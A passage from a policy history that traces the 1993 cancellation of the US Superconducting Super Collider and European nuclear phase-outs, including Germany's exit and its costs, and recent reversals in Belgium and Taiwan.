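The Senate never voted against the collider. The House and Senate pass separate versions of each spending bill, and a conference committee, made up largely of members of the two appropriations committees, settles the differences. In 1992 the House voted to end the project, but the Senate voted to keep it. The Senate prevailed in the final bill, infuriating the project's opponents in the House.

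Supporters tried the same approach in 1993. Most House members of the conference committee favored the collider, although the House had voted 280 to 150 against it. They and the senators kept Boehlert and Slattery out of the negotiations and agreed to the full $640 million Clinton had requested.

When the bill came back to the House on October 19, members voted 264 to 159 against cutting off debate, then 282 to 143 to return the bill to the conference committee with instructions to terminate the collider. Boehlert had asked them whether they would be "sabotaged by a small group of appropriations conferees". The vote had become a test of whether the House or a few senior appropriators controlled spending, so some members who didn't much mind the collider could have had a reason to vote against it.

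Johnston conceded that the House's message was unmistakable. On October 21 the conference committee, this time with Boehlert and Slattery present, ended the project in a two-hour meeting (AIP, *It's Over*, 1993). Clinton signed the bill with regret.

Of the 113 members first elected in 1992 who took part in the key House vote, 81 opposed the collider. Many had campaigned on cutting spending and knew little about the project. Without the new members, the House would still have voted against the collider, with about 200 opposed and fewer than 120 in favor.

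### The space station and the Large Hadron Collider

On June 23, 1993, the House spared NASA's space station by 216 votes to 215, according to Vote Smart. The next day it voted 280 to 150 against the collider. Both programs were expensive, over budget and hard to justify to a Congress worried about the deficit. The station may have had the weaker scientific case. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) describes the reasons for building the station as rather weak and its cost as more than three times that of the European collider.

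But the space station supported many more jobs, in many more places. A spokesman for the collider's laboratory told AIP that the project was big enough to be visible but had too few jobs to outweigh the wish to cancel it. The collider employed about 2,000 people in Texas and was linked to about 13,000 jobs elsewhere. The station also had foreign partners, including Japan, so jobs may not be the whole explanation. The jobs also gave the station little protection. The House rejected an attempt to end it by a margin of 56 votes in 1992, but a year later one changed vote would have reversed the result.

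CERN's Large Hadron Collider was subject to different rules and was completed despite rising costs. Its estimated cost rose more than 50%, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. The total, including labor and equipment that governments supplied directly, was nearly $10 billion. An accident in 2008 disabled dozens of its magnets, but the collider still began operating, and in 2012 its scientists announced that they had found the Higgs boson.

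*Tunnel Visions*, a history of the American project by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, emphasizes how CERN governs itself. The science ministries of its member countries sit on a council that usually decides by consensus, and this council handled the problem when CERN's collider ran far over budget in 2001. No single parliament could end the project in an annual vote, and no legislative committee could make its managers testify under oath. The council also gave scientists in other fields a way to object before construction began, because the ministries had to consider those fields' budgets too. American scientists with the same objections had to take them to newspapers and congressional hearings.

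CERN also built more cheaply. It put the new collider in a 17-mile tunnel it already had, and its experienced staff reported to a physicist, Lyndon Evans, who had worked on proton colliders for decades. Riordan and his coauthors estimate that building in Texas instead of beside Fermilab, the accelerator laboratory in Illinois, added about $2 billion to the Super Collider's cost. They admit that Congress would have been unlikely to give one state such a large project without a competition.

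Riordan concludes that the American collider was too large and expensive for a single country to lead. He thinks that a machine with half the energy, or a $1 billion extension of Fermilab, would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson long before CERN did. This argument benefits from hindsight, because the physicists who chose 40 trillion electron volts could not have known that the Higgs boson was light enough for a smaller machine to find. Congress might also have cancelled a cheaper project, although a smaller one would have needed fewer votes to save it and fewer managers from outside physics.

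CERN's protection from annual votes weakens the idea that rising costs alone were enough to end the American collider. It does not show that CERN's collider was a better investment, because the same protection would have made a bad project hard to stop.

### Why the House turned

Thomas Kirk, who helped design the collider and later helped close it, told the APS panel that other large physics projects had doubled in cost during design and still received enough money to finish. "This number, in my judgment, was not what killed the SSC," he said.

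The dates partly support him. The official estimate had already reached $8.25 billion when the House backed the collider by 251 votes to 165 in 1991, and it was unchanged when the House voted 232 to 181 against it in June 1992. Opponents were using much higher figures by then, and Jeffreys put the true cost at nearly $12 billion a few weeks before the vote. But the Energy Department had not announced a new increase that could explain why so many members changed sides.

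The deficit is a better explanation for the timing. It was about $300 billion a year and became a leading issue in the 1992 election, after a period of economic weakness. Slattery told the House in June 1993 that the vote was, in a word, about money (AIP, *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding*, 1993). Science magazine polled the members who had switched sides between the 1992 and 1993 votes, and most said they still approved of the collider but felt obliged to attack the deficit (*A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat*). The poll fits the timing but is not conclusive, because politicians have reasons to describe an unpopular choice as a duty.

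The $640 million at stake in the vote was about 0.2% of the deficit, and Congress spent it on closing the project. The vote's immediate value was mostly symbolic, and the larger saving, the $9 billion needed to finish the collider, would come later. The physicist Steven Weinberg, who visited dozens of members of Congress to argue for the collider, thought they needed a symbolic cut and chose a project that neither they nor their voters understood.

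Poor management made the collider easier to attack. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) found that the laboratory still lacked the reliable cost-tracking system its contract required. The main building contractor was 51% over budget on the work done by then. If that trend continued, construction budgeted at $1.25 billion would cost about $630 million more. The Energy Department replied that it was too early to rely on such trends.

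Physics Today attributes much of the trouble to a struggle for control of the project. James Watkins, a retired admiral who became energy secretary in 1989, distrusted academics as managers. He put a former construction executive in charge of the project over the objections of the universities that ran the laboratory, and the department set up its own office in Texas with about 100 people. The laboratory's director, Roy Schwitters, reportedly called this oversight "the revenge of the C students". Kirk recalled that the manager responsible for the magnet team had no experience with magnets or very low temperatures.

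Riordan writes that the managers had the project under better control after 1992, but its reputation in Congress had not recovered. Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, a supporter, said the questionable expenses were small but were about the only part of the project members could understand. Bad management therefore probably lost the collider votes in 1993. It is less likely to explain the first defeat, which came before the most damaging audits.

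The end of the Cold War also weakened an argument for the collider. Reagan's officials had presented it as a way to restore American leadership in science, which seemed less urgent after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In May 1993, the GAO's *Federal Research* reported that the research would bring no direct benefit to national security. But the space station survived, even though it had lost much of the same justification. Both programs now depended more on arguments about jobs and budgets, and the collider's case on those was weaker.

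Clinton gave the project less help than Bush had. He and his energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, wrote letters to Congress but made no calls and offered no concessions. Texas had also lost two of its most powerful members of Congress, and its two Republican senators were attacking Clinton's economic plan. Stronger support might have narrowed the margin in 1993, but the House had voted to end the collider a year earlier even though Bush was asking for a large increase in its budget. The Senate rescued the project that year after Bush toured the site in July.

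The deficit best explains why the House wanted to cut spending in 1992 and 1993, and the concentration of benefits in Texas helps explain why it chose the collider. Cost growth mattered because it coincided with both. A project whose cost doubled might well have survived if Congress had had money to spare, or if half the states had benefited economically from it.

### Flooded tunnels and a $720 million settlement

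Energy Department officials first guessed that closing the collider would take five years and cost $1.1 billion. By March 1994 their estimate was $568 million, not counting a settlement with Texas, according to GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994). The estimate included $173 million to settle subcontracts and $78 million in severance for 2,595 employees, who received 60 days' pay, a $15,000 allowance and continued insurance. Part of the saving came from letting the tunnel fill with water instead of refilling it with earth.

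The department cancelled all but two of the 1,278 subcontracts it considered. Finishing the larger of the two would cost another $544,000, while cancelling it would cost about $632,000, so the department let the supplier complete the parts. For the project as a whole, finishing would have cost more than cancelling.

Texas claimed a refund of $539 million. In the settlement it received $145 million in cash, a $65 million grant to turn the first small accelerator into a cancer treatment center, and land, buildings and equipment valued at $510 million, according to American Banker's *Texas to get $720 million from U.S. under settlement accord for collider*. Including the cash and the grant, closing the project cost the federal government less than a tenth of what finishing it would have.

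The valuation of the property proved optimistic. By September 1995, Texas was trying to auction the accelerator and some of the office space (*Super slump*, Down To Earth, 1995). In 2006 the businessman Johnnie Bryan Hunt bought the site to build a data storage center, but a few months later he died after a fall. A chemical manufacturer bought the site in 2012.

The government had bought 16,000 acres and nearly 200 homes for the project and had demolished Boz, a community of about 400 people, to make room for part of the laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). About half of the collider's scientists left physics, some of them for jobs in finance. Opponents in other fields gained little because Congress did not give them the savings. American particle physicists turned to CERN. *How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD* (2018) reports that the Energy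 Department recommended spending $531 million on the Large Hadron Collider in 1997. Americans later took part in the search that found the Higgs boson.

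## National nuclear phase-outs, from Austria in 1978 to Germany in 2023

Several European countries decided to phase out nuclear power altogether rather than cancel a single project. Austria did this in 1978, when its only nuclear power plant was finished but had never run. Italy closed working plants after a vote in 1987, and Germany closed its reactors in stages, the last of them in 2023. Sweden decided in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, but first doubled its number of running reactors. National referendums in Austria, Sweden and Italy gave voters a direct chance to block nuclear power, while none of the American programs had to pass such a vote.

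### Austria rejects a finished plant

The Zwentendorf plant stands on the Danube, about 20 miles from Vienna. A government of the conservative People's Party approved it in 1969 (House of Austrian History, *Nuclear Power Plants in Austria*). The 700-megawatt plant cost 8 billion schillings to build, or about $1 billion in 1987 money (Meadows 1987).

By June 1978 the Zwentendorf plant was complete and had every permit it needed, and close to 100% of the investment was already sunk. *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, a retrospective by the Austrian anti-nuclear group PLAGE, describes "We can't waste all that money!" as the strongest argument for starting the plant.

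*Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (Kirchhof 2020), a history covering five countries, traces Austria's opposition to nuclear power to a small start in 1969, when doctors in Lower Austria warned about radiation. Most of the early opponents were conservatives, and some belonged to health groups with roots in the eugenics movement. In Vorarlberg, the westernmost state, up to 20,000 people marched against a reactor that Switzerland planned to build just across the border. Maoist students joined the movement in 1975.

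Bruno Kreisky's Social Democratic government assumed that people objected to nuclear power because they knew too little about it, so in October 1976 it began a series of public debates between experts in ten cities. Opponents filled the halls. About 1,000 people came to the Vienna debate in January 1977, 90% of them opponents, and they elected their own chairman. The government's campaign gave scattered local opposition groups national news coverage and a reason to unite.

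Both large parties had supported the Zwentendorf plant, and Kreisky wanted the People's Party to share responsibility for starting it. The party refused because, according to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, it hoped to repeat the success of Sweden's opposition parties, which had won the 1976 election partly by attacking the government's nuclear policy. In the summer of 1978 the People's Party leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks with Kreisky. The party now supported nuclear power in principle but said that the plant's safety was unproven. Kreisky had enough seats to approve the plant alone, but he did not want his party to take all the blame for a project that both parties had backed, so he called a referendum, an idea he had previously rejected.

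Polls had predicted a clear majority for the plant, but on November 5, 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected it, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Lower Austria, where the plant stands, narrowly voted to start it, and Vienna voted 55% in favor, but 84% of voters in Vorarlberg were against. Vorarlberg had campaigned against the Swiss reactor and had a history of defying the federal government. In 1964, some 20,000 people there stopped the government from naming a ship after a Social Democratic president.

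Turnout was only 64%, compared with more than 91% in the parliamentary elections of the 1970s. Kirchhof attributes the defeat to the Social Democrats' failure to get their supporters to the polls. Bayer puts more weight on conservatives who favored nuclear power but stayed home because the People's Party had told its supporters to follow their consciences. Many people in the party's strongholds did not vote.

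Shortly before the referendum, Kreisky also told reporters, "I don't want to say that I certainly won't resign." He probably hoped to rouse his own supporters, but the remark also gave his opponents a reason to vote against a plant they might otherwise have accepted. The margin was so small that any of these factors could have decided the result.

Kreisky did not resign. In December 1978 parliament unanimously banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity. According to Kirchhof, lifting the ban would take a two-thirds majority in parliament and another referendum. The law kept nuclear power out of the May 1979 election campaign, which suited both parties. Kreisky's party won its best result since the war.

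The dispute over Austria's Zwentendorf plant continued after 1978. Its owners, a group of energy companies, kept it in potentially working order with 200 employees until 1985, according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*. In 1980 the trade unions led a fairly successful petition to start the plant, and public opinion moved in their favor. Kreisky's successor, Fred Sinowatz, tried to arrange a second referendum in March 1985 but could not get the votes in parliament. The owners then decided to liquidate the company, and sold the fuel to the United States and the parts to any buyer. Zwentendorf had cost about 14 billion schillings, including upkeep and liquidation.

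Support for nuclear power in Austria collapsed after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Bayer argues that the national consensus against nuclear power formed only then, although Austrians often date it to the 1978 vote, and that party competition did more than the protest movement to produce it. For more than six years after the vote, the plant could still have opened if the two parties had agreed.

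### Sweden's long timetable

Sweden was planning 24 reactors in the early 1970s. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Hannes Alfvén turned against nuclear power and persuaded Thorbjörn Fälldin, leader of the traditionally agrarian Centre Party, to do the same. Fälldin became prime minister in 1976, but his coalition partners supported nuclear power, and the government split over the issue two years later.

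Swedish activists began collecting signatures for a referendum in March 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened later that month, and a week after it the Social Democratic leader Olof Palme, who had opposed a referendum, agreed to one. The activists expected a choice between closing the reactors and building more, but Parliament offered three options, and the parties that favored nuclear power divided their support between two of them. Kirchhof gives the results.

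| Option | Main supporters | Proposal | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Conservatives | Run 12 reactors, then phase them out as jobs and welfare allow | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, with public ownership | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party and Communists | Close the six operating reactors within ten years | 38.7% |

All three options in Sweden's 1980 referendum promised a nuclear phase-out, but 58% of voters chose options that would first double the number of reactors from six to twelve. Parliament set 2010 as the date for closing them all. The power companies started up the remaining six, which were larger than the first six, and by 1985 Sweden was generating three times as much nuclear electricity as at the time of the referendum. The government paid the companies about 4 billion crowns because the vote had delayed some of the reactors.

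The extra electricity soon gave nuclear power new defenders. Demand had grown more slowly than forecast, so in 1983 the state power company, Vattenfall, cut its prices to find buyers. About half of the additional power went to heating houses. Households and factories that had come to rely on cheap electricity now stood to lose from a phase-out, a form of policy feedback that helped protect the nuclear program.

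After Chernobyl, Sweden's energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, won parliament's approval to close one reactor in 1994 and another in 1996, and called the decision "irreversible". Industry and the trade unions objected that the closures would lead to job losses. In 1990 a union leader took over responsibility for energy policy, and in 1991 three parties agreed to postpone the closures indefinitely.

In 1980, Swedish politicians promised to close all the country's reactors by 2010. The distant deadline required little of them, and their successors were free to break the promise. Sweden shut the two reactors at Barsebäck, which stood only 20 kilometers from Copenhagen and had long annoyed the Danish government, in 1999 and 2005. The other ten were still running in 2010, when parliament voted to let new reactors replace old ones. Owners later closed four more for economic reasons.

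### Italy's indirect vote

Italy held a referendum on nuclear power on November 8 and 9, 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl. Environmental groups, the Greens, the Communist youth organization and several left-wing parties organized it, according to the Environment & Society Portal, and about 65% of the electorate took part.

In the referendum, Italians voted on three technical questions, not on whether to give up nuclear power. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, they abolished the central government's power to choose a nuclear site when a region failed to do so (80.6% in favor), payments to towns that accepted nuclear or coal plants (79.7%), and the right of the state electricity company, ENEL, to join nuclear projects abroad (71.8%).

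The result made it very hard to find a site for any new plant, but it did not oblige the government to close the old ones. The Christian Democratic prime minister, Giovanni Goria, tried to finish two reactors at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome, but by then the largest parties had turned against nuclear power. Kirchhof traces part of the Communists' shift to the campaign against American missiles in Italy in the early 1980s, in which peace activists and opponents of local reactors joined forces.

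Italy's Latina plant shut in December 1987, and in July 1990 the government decided to close the country's last two operating reactors, at Caorso and Trino (World Nuclear Association, *Nuclear Power in Italy*). The government converted the nearly complete plant at Montalto di Castro to a conventional power station.

Work on two experimental reactors also ended. PEC, which was to test fuel for breeder reactors, had cost 1.56 trillion lire by the end of 1986 and was 70% complete. Finishing the remaining 30% at the same average cost would have taken about 670 billion lire more, but the project's costs had been rising for years.

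The other, a heavy-water reactor called CIRENE, is a clear case of escalation. In 1982 a government commission decided that work was too far advanced to stop, even though officials no longer expected the design to have any commercial value. Builders finished the reactor in 1987, the year of the referendum, and it never ran.

### Kalkar and the German movement

Germany's anti-nuclear movement grew out of local disputes. In February 1975 wine farmers and other residents of Wyhl, in the southwest, occupied the site of a planned reactor with help from French activists. They stayed for nine months, and the plant was never built. Protests at Brokdorf, in the north, turned violent in 1976. In 1977 critics of nuclear power founded the Öko-Institut in Freiburg, which gave the movement its own experts. In 1980 activists helped found the Green Party.

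The movement's most expensive target was a breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. Like Clinch River, it was a sodium-cooled demonstration plant of about 300 megawatts, and its supporters justified it by the scarcity of uranium. German, Belgian and Dutch companies began building it in 1973. Around 50,000 people demonstrated against it in 1977, and construction later stopped for four years while a parliamentary commission examined the reactor's safety.

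The price rose fourteenfold, from 500 million marks to 7 billion, or about €3.6 billion. This increase was larger than Clinch River's, but it did not stop the German project. The builders finished the plant in 1985 and had sodium circulating through its pipes. It needed only fuel and a permit to operate.

The federal and state governments share responsibility for licensing nuclear plants in Germany, so either can come close to vetoing one. The Social Democratic government of North Rhine-Westphalia refused the permit, saying nobody could calculate the risks. The federal government supported the plant and had the legal power to overrule the state, but after Chernobyl, and with a national election due in January 1987, its ministers did not want sole responsibility for such an unpopular reactor.

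Keeping the idle plant ready cost 105 million marks a year. Electricity demand had grown more slowly than expected, and the power companies had lost interest. In March 1991 the federal research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, ended the project. Starting the reactor would have contaminated parts of it, making the site expensive to clean up and impossible to reuse.

In 1995 the government sold the complex to a Dutch businessman for €2.5 million, less than a thousandth of what it had cost, because demolition would have cost another €75 million. He turned it into an amusement park with hotels, restaurants and a climbing wall.

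### What the owner of a working plant loses

The reactors at Kalkar and Zwentendorf never earned any revenue, whereas most of the reactors that Germany later closed had been producing electricity for sale for decades. This difference changes both the economics and the politics of closing a reactor.

In a hypothetical example, a plant costs €4 billion to build and then earns €300 million a year above its running costs for 40 years. If the government closes it on opening day, the owner loses €12 billion in future earnings and still owes the construction debt. If the government closes it after 30 years, the owner has already earned €9 billion and loses only the remaining €3 billion. Interest would change the figures but not the pattern. By then the construction debt may also be fully repaid, in which case customers would not have to keep paying for a plant that does not run, as Long Islanders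 did with Shoreham.

Opponents of an unfinished project can promise to save the money needed to finish it, as they did with Clinch River and the Super Collider. Closing a working nuclear plant saves the cost of running it, repairing it and handling further waste, but someone then has to replace its electricity. The consequences show up later in fuel bills, imports and air pollution.

Once a reactor has run, its owner must pay to dismantle it, whether it closes early or late. Owners who never start a plant mostly avoid this expense.

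Fewer contractors also have a stake in defending a plant once it is running. Construction of the last West German power reactors to enter service began in 1982, and the last of them joined the grid in 1989. By 2011 contractors had no large domestic projects to lose. The power companies still had a strong interest in running the plants, but each plant lost economic value as it aged.

### The negotiated exit and the extension

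Germany's Social Democrats resolved in 1986, after Chernobyl, to phase out nuclear power within ten years. In 1998 they formed a national government with the Greens. Closing the plants at once would have risked large compensation claims, so the government negotiated with the power companies and signed an agreement in 2000. Parliament made it law in 2002.

The law gave each plant a fixed volume of electricity that it could still generate, after which it would have to close. The legal blog Sustainable Energy Law (2016) calls these the "residual" volumes. They corresponded to a working life of a little over 30 years. Companies could transfer volumes between plants, generally from older to newer ones. The companies gave up the later years of operation but kept enough time to earn back much of their investment.

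The long timetable had the same weakness as Sweden's, because a later government could change it. A coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats took office under Angela Merkel in 2009, and in 2010 it extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years, according to Clean Energy Wire (2016). Most of the oldest plants gained about eight years and the newer ones 14. The government called nuclear power a "bridging technology" that would supply electricity until renewables could take over.

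On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan, and three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down. Three days later, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension of German reactors' operating lives. Eight of the country's 17 reactors, with about 41% of its nuclear capacity, shut down immediately or stayed offline, and none restarted. In June, parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the other nine by the end of 2022.

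The dates below come from a list of reactors in Kirchhof.

| Reactors | Expected closure under the 2000–2002 exit | After the 2010 extension | After Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight shut in 2011 | 2008 to 2016 | 2016 to 2030 | 2011 |
| The other nine | 2014 to 2022 | 2028 to 2036 | 2015 to 2022 |

The new deadlines were a drastic change from the extension, but not from the original exit. According to the earlier forecasts, seven of the eight reactors that shut in 2011 should already have closed or would have closed by 2012. None of the other nine had to close before its originally expected date. The comparison is rough because the 2002 law limited how much electricity plants could generate rather than how many years they could run, and some plants had used their allowances more slowly than expected.

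### Why Merkel changed course

Baden-Württemberg, a southwestern state with four reactors, was due to vote on March 27, 2011, 16 days after the earthquake. Merkel's party had governed it since 1953. The state's premier, Stefan Mappus, was a prominent supporter of nuclear power, and his government had recently bought a large share of EnBW, which ran the reactors. Suspending the extension was an obvious attempt to limit the electoral damage, but it failed. The Greens won 24% of the vote and formed a government with the Social Democrats, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green premier of a German state.

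The election helps explain why Merkel acted within days, but it explains less well why she kept to the exit after her party had lost power in that state. Merkel told parliament in June that Fukushima had changed her view of nuclear power, because even a country as technically advanced as Japan had failed to control the risks. She may well have been sincere, but politicians in France and Britain saw the same accident and kept their reactors.

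Unlike those countries, Germany had an exit law to return to. The power companies had been planning for closure until a few months earlier, so officials did not have to invent a timetable or prove that the country could manage without nuclear power. The extension was less than half a year old, so few people had come to depend on it.

Party competition also made the extension politically harder to keep. The Social Democrats and the Greens had both opposed it and could offer themselves as an alternative government. By accepting the exit, Merkel took away one of their best issues and removed a major obstacle to future coalitions with the Greens.

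Nuclear power was losing other defenders too. The engineering union IG Metall had begun cooperating with the anti-nuclear movement because it expected jobs in renewable energy, and after Fukushima the head of the mining, chemicals and energy union stopped questioning the exit. Siemens, which had dominated German reactor construction, left the nuclear business in September 2011. The growth of an alternative industry had given workers and companies other interests to defend, which is one of the ways Jacobs and Weaver expect a policy to lose support.

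The power companies remained opposed, but they had only the courts left.

### The court ruling and the settlement

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, and the court normally does not let governments claim the property rights that protect private owners. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) made an exception for Vattenfall because German law is open to European law.

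Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out. The nuclear companies had argued that the law took their property by cancelling allowances to generate set amounts of electricity. The court held that the allowances granted in 2002 and 2010 were not property in their own right, so parliament could generally withdraw the 2010 extension without paying for the lost output.

According to the settlement text published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, the judges found two violations of the companies' property rights. First, some companies had invested in their plants between October 28, 2010, and March 16, 2011, because they trusted the extension, and the law had made those investments worthless. Second, the law had set fixed closing dates without ensuring that Vattenfall and RWE could use up their 2002 volumes in their own plants. The two companies were entitled to a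 reasonable adjustment for the unused volumes.

The court gave parliament until the end of June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament passed an amendment in time, but the court ruled in 2020 that the amendment had never taken effect (Federal Constitutional Court, *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020). In March 2021 the government and the companies agreed on compensation of about €2.43 billion, ending years of litigation (German Federal Government, *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*). The amounts below are from Greentech Media.

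| Company | Payment, in millions of euros | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | Electricity it could no longer generate |
| RWE | 880 | Mostly electricity it could no longer generate |
| EnBW | 80 | Investments after the 2010 extension |
| E.ON | 42.5 | Investments after the 2010 extension |

Most of RWE's payment was for its reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, which joined the grid in 1986 and shut in 1988. The 2002 law still gave RWE an allowance of electricity for the reactor that other plants could generate. Germany's environment ministry calculated the compensation at €33.22 for each of 25.9 million megawatt-hours, or €860 million.

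E.ON said in 2016 that it had invested several hundred million euros because of the extension, according to FluxEnergie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*. It received far less, partly because the court protected only investments made during those four and a half months. The companies received almost no compensation for their main loss, the extra years of operation they had gained in 2010.

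Germany's last three reactors, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim II, were due to close at the end of 2022. After Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, the government kept them open for another three and a half months. They shut on April 15, 2023, according to GRS's *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), an overview by a German reactor safety organization, and a Christian Democratic push to restart them in 2025 failed.

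### Was the German exit worth its cost?

The best-known estimate of the German phase-out's effects is unfavorable. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha studied the loss of more than half of Germany's nuclear capacity after Fukushima. They used hourly power plant records and a machine learning model to estimate how much each source of electricity would have produced without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the nuclear power.

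The resulting cost to society was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from fossil fuels. An earlier version by Jarvis and colleagues, from 2019, had put the cost at about $12 billion a year. It estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). Those deaths accounted for over 70% of the $12 billion, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million per life. A lower value per life would substantially reduce the estimated cost but not the number of deaths.

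Consumers paid higher prices, while most electricity producers earned more, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. Even at the low end of the 2022 estimate, the cost in one year exceeds the entire €2.43 billion settlement. What a government pays the owners of closed plants can therefore be a small part of the cost of closing them.

The benefits of the phase-out are a lower risk of an accident and less radioactive waste. Jarvis and colleagues found that even the largest estimates of these benefits were far below $12 billion a year. The size of the gap depends on the likelihood and cost of a disaster. If an accident did €200 billion of damage, there would have to be one every 250 to 670 years of reactor operation for ten reactors to cause an expected loss of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about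 14,000 years in total, with two disasters of the highest severity, at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

If an accident in densely populated Germany cost €2 trillion instead, the exit would break even at one accident in every 2,500 to 6,700 reactor-years. The upper figure is close to the historical rate of one in 7,000. Justifying the exit on safety grounds therefore requires assuming that an accident would be extremely expensive, that German reactors were riskier than the world average, or that people were willing to pay a great deal to avoid even an unlikely disaster. The last is a reasonable preference, and many Germans seem to have held it. Kirchhof notes that politicians and historians in Germany mostly regard the phase-out as a democratic success, while many foreign observers consider it misguided.

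Defenders also argue that the exit may have reduced coal use by encouraging investment in wind and solar power, a benefit that a study based on the hourly operation of existing plants could easily miss. Renewable sources supplied about 17% of Germany's electricity in 2010 and more than half in 2023, while coal-fired generation roughly halved. But the renewable plants would have displaced even more coal if the reactors had stayed open, so this argument holds only to the extent that Germany would have built fewer renewable plants without the exit.

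Merkel's 2011 decision accounts for only part of the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out. Most of the plants would have run into the late 2020s or the 2030s if the 2010 extension had survived, but under the 2002 law, most of the reactors that shut in 2011 would have closed within a few years anyway. Much of the pollution that followed the post-Fukushima closures therefore resulted from the exit negotiated in 2000, which Merkel had briefly postponed.

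## Phase-outs reopened or repealed, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, several governments began to change their minds about giving up nuclear power. Belgium extended the lives of two reactors and then repealed its exit law, and Spain postponed the closure of two more. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025, and in November 2026 its voters called for a return to nuclear power. Italy and Sweden changed their laws to prepare for new reactors, and Switzerland will vote on lifting its ban on them. None of these six countries has yet restarted a reactor that had closed under a phase-out.

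### Belgium repeals its exit law

Belgium's exit law of January 2003 banned new reactors and required all seven existing ones to close. Amendments in 2013 and 2015 gave the oldest reactors another ten years. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the two youngest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, had almost four years left. A Green energy minister negotiated with Engie, the French company whose subsidiary Electrabel runs the plants, to keep both reactors open until 2035.

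According to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026), Engie got the Belgian state to take half the ownership of the two reactors and to assume its nuclear waste liabilities in return for a fixed payment of €15 billion. The physical work was modest. Each reactor was offline for a little over three months in 2025 for inspection and maintenance, and both were running again by October.

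In May 2025 Belgium's federal parliament repealed the 2003 nuclear phase-out law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Three of the seven reactors had already closed, and two more closed after the repeal, Tihange 1 in September and Doel 2 in December. Engie no longer had to close them, but the repeal did not require it to keep them open. Its subsidiary Electrabel had prepared the safety studies for long-term operation only for Doel 4 and Tihange 3.

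In April 2026 the government signed a letter of intent with Engie to negotiate buying all seven reactors and taking on their staff and the obligation to dismantle them. The two sides hoped to agree on the main terms by October 1. They missed that deadline and a second one on November 4, then gave themselves until December 12. In a joint statement they said that "significant differences remain", particularly over the price.

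Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws for a compulsory takeover if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). The state would set Engie's compensation, and Engie could challenge the amount in court while the government proceeded. New York gave its power authority similar powers in 1986, but to close Shoreham. De Wever's threat may be mainly a bargaining tactic, and The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal* (2026) notes doubts that it is realistic. Even if the two sides agree in December, a final contract could take years, as their previous negotiation took three.

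### Taiwan votes to return

Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986, while its rival, the Kuomintang, built all six of the island's working reactors, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From "Nuclear-Free Homeland" to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). After winning the 2016 election, the Democratic Progressives wrote a phase-out into law. Each reactor would close when its 40-year license expired, the last in 2025.

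Voters abolished that provision in a referendum in November 2018. Two months later the economics minister announced that there would still be no extensions or restarts, and the reactors continued to close as their licenses ran out. The last, Maanshan 2, shut in May 2025, days after the opposition parties, which held a majority in the legislature, changed the law to allow 20-year license renewals. In a referendum that August, a clear majority voted to restart the plant, but turnout was too low for the measure to pass.

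The state-owned utility, Taipower, applied in March 2026 to restart Maanshan's two reactors. By September, the regulator was close to approving the plan, and the Kuomintang was demanding that President William Lai apologize for the phase-out (Taipei Times, *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn*, 2026). The regulator finished its review later that month. Taipower must still inspect the plant and assess its aging equipment and earthquake safety, and the economics minister has said the plant could reopen in 2028 at the earliest (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan*, 2026).

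On November 28, 2026, Taiwan voted again, on whether to use nuclear power to revitalize the economy and abolish the nuclear-free policy. Preliminary results showed 7.4 million votes in favor and 4.6 million against, or 62% to 38%. Supporters made up 37% of eligible voters, above the required 25%. But World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the result does not authorize a restart or automatically repeal the remaining phase-out provisions. A cabinet spokesperson responded by promising to speed up renewable energy.

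The 2018 vote achieved little because the government and the utility had other plans. The prospects are better this time because the law now allows longer licenses and Taipower has already applied for one.

### Spain postpones two closures

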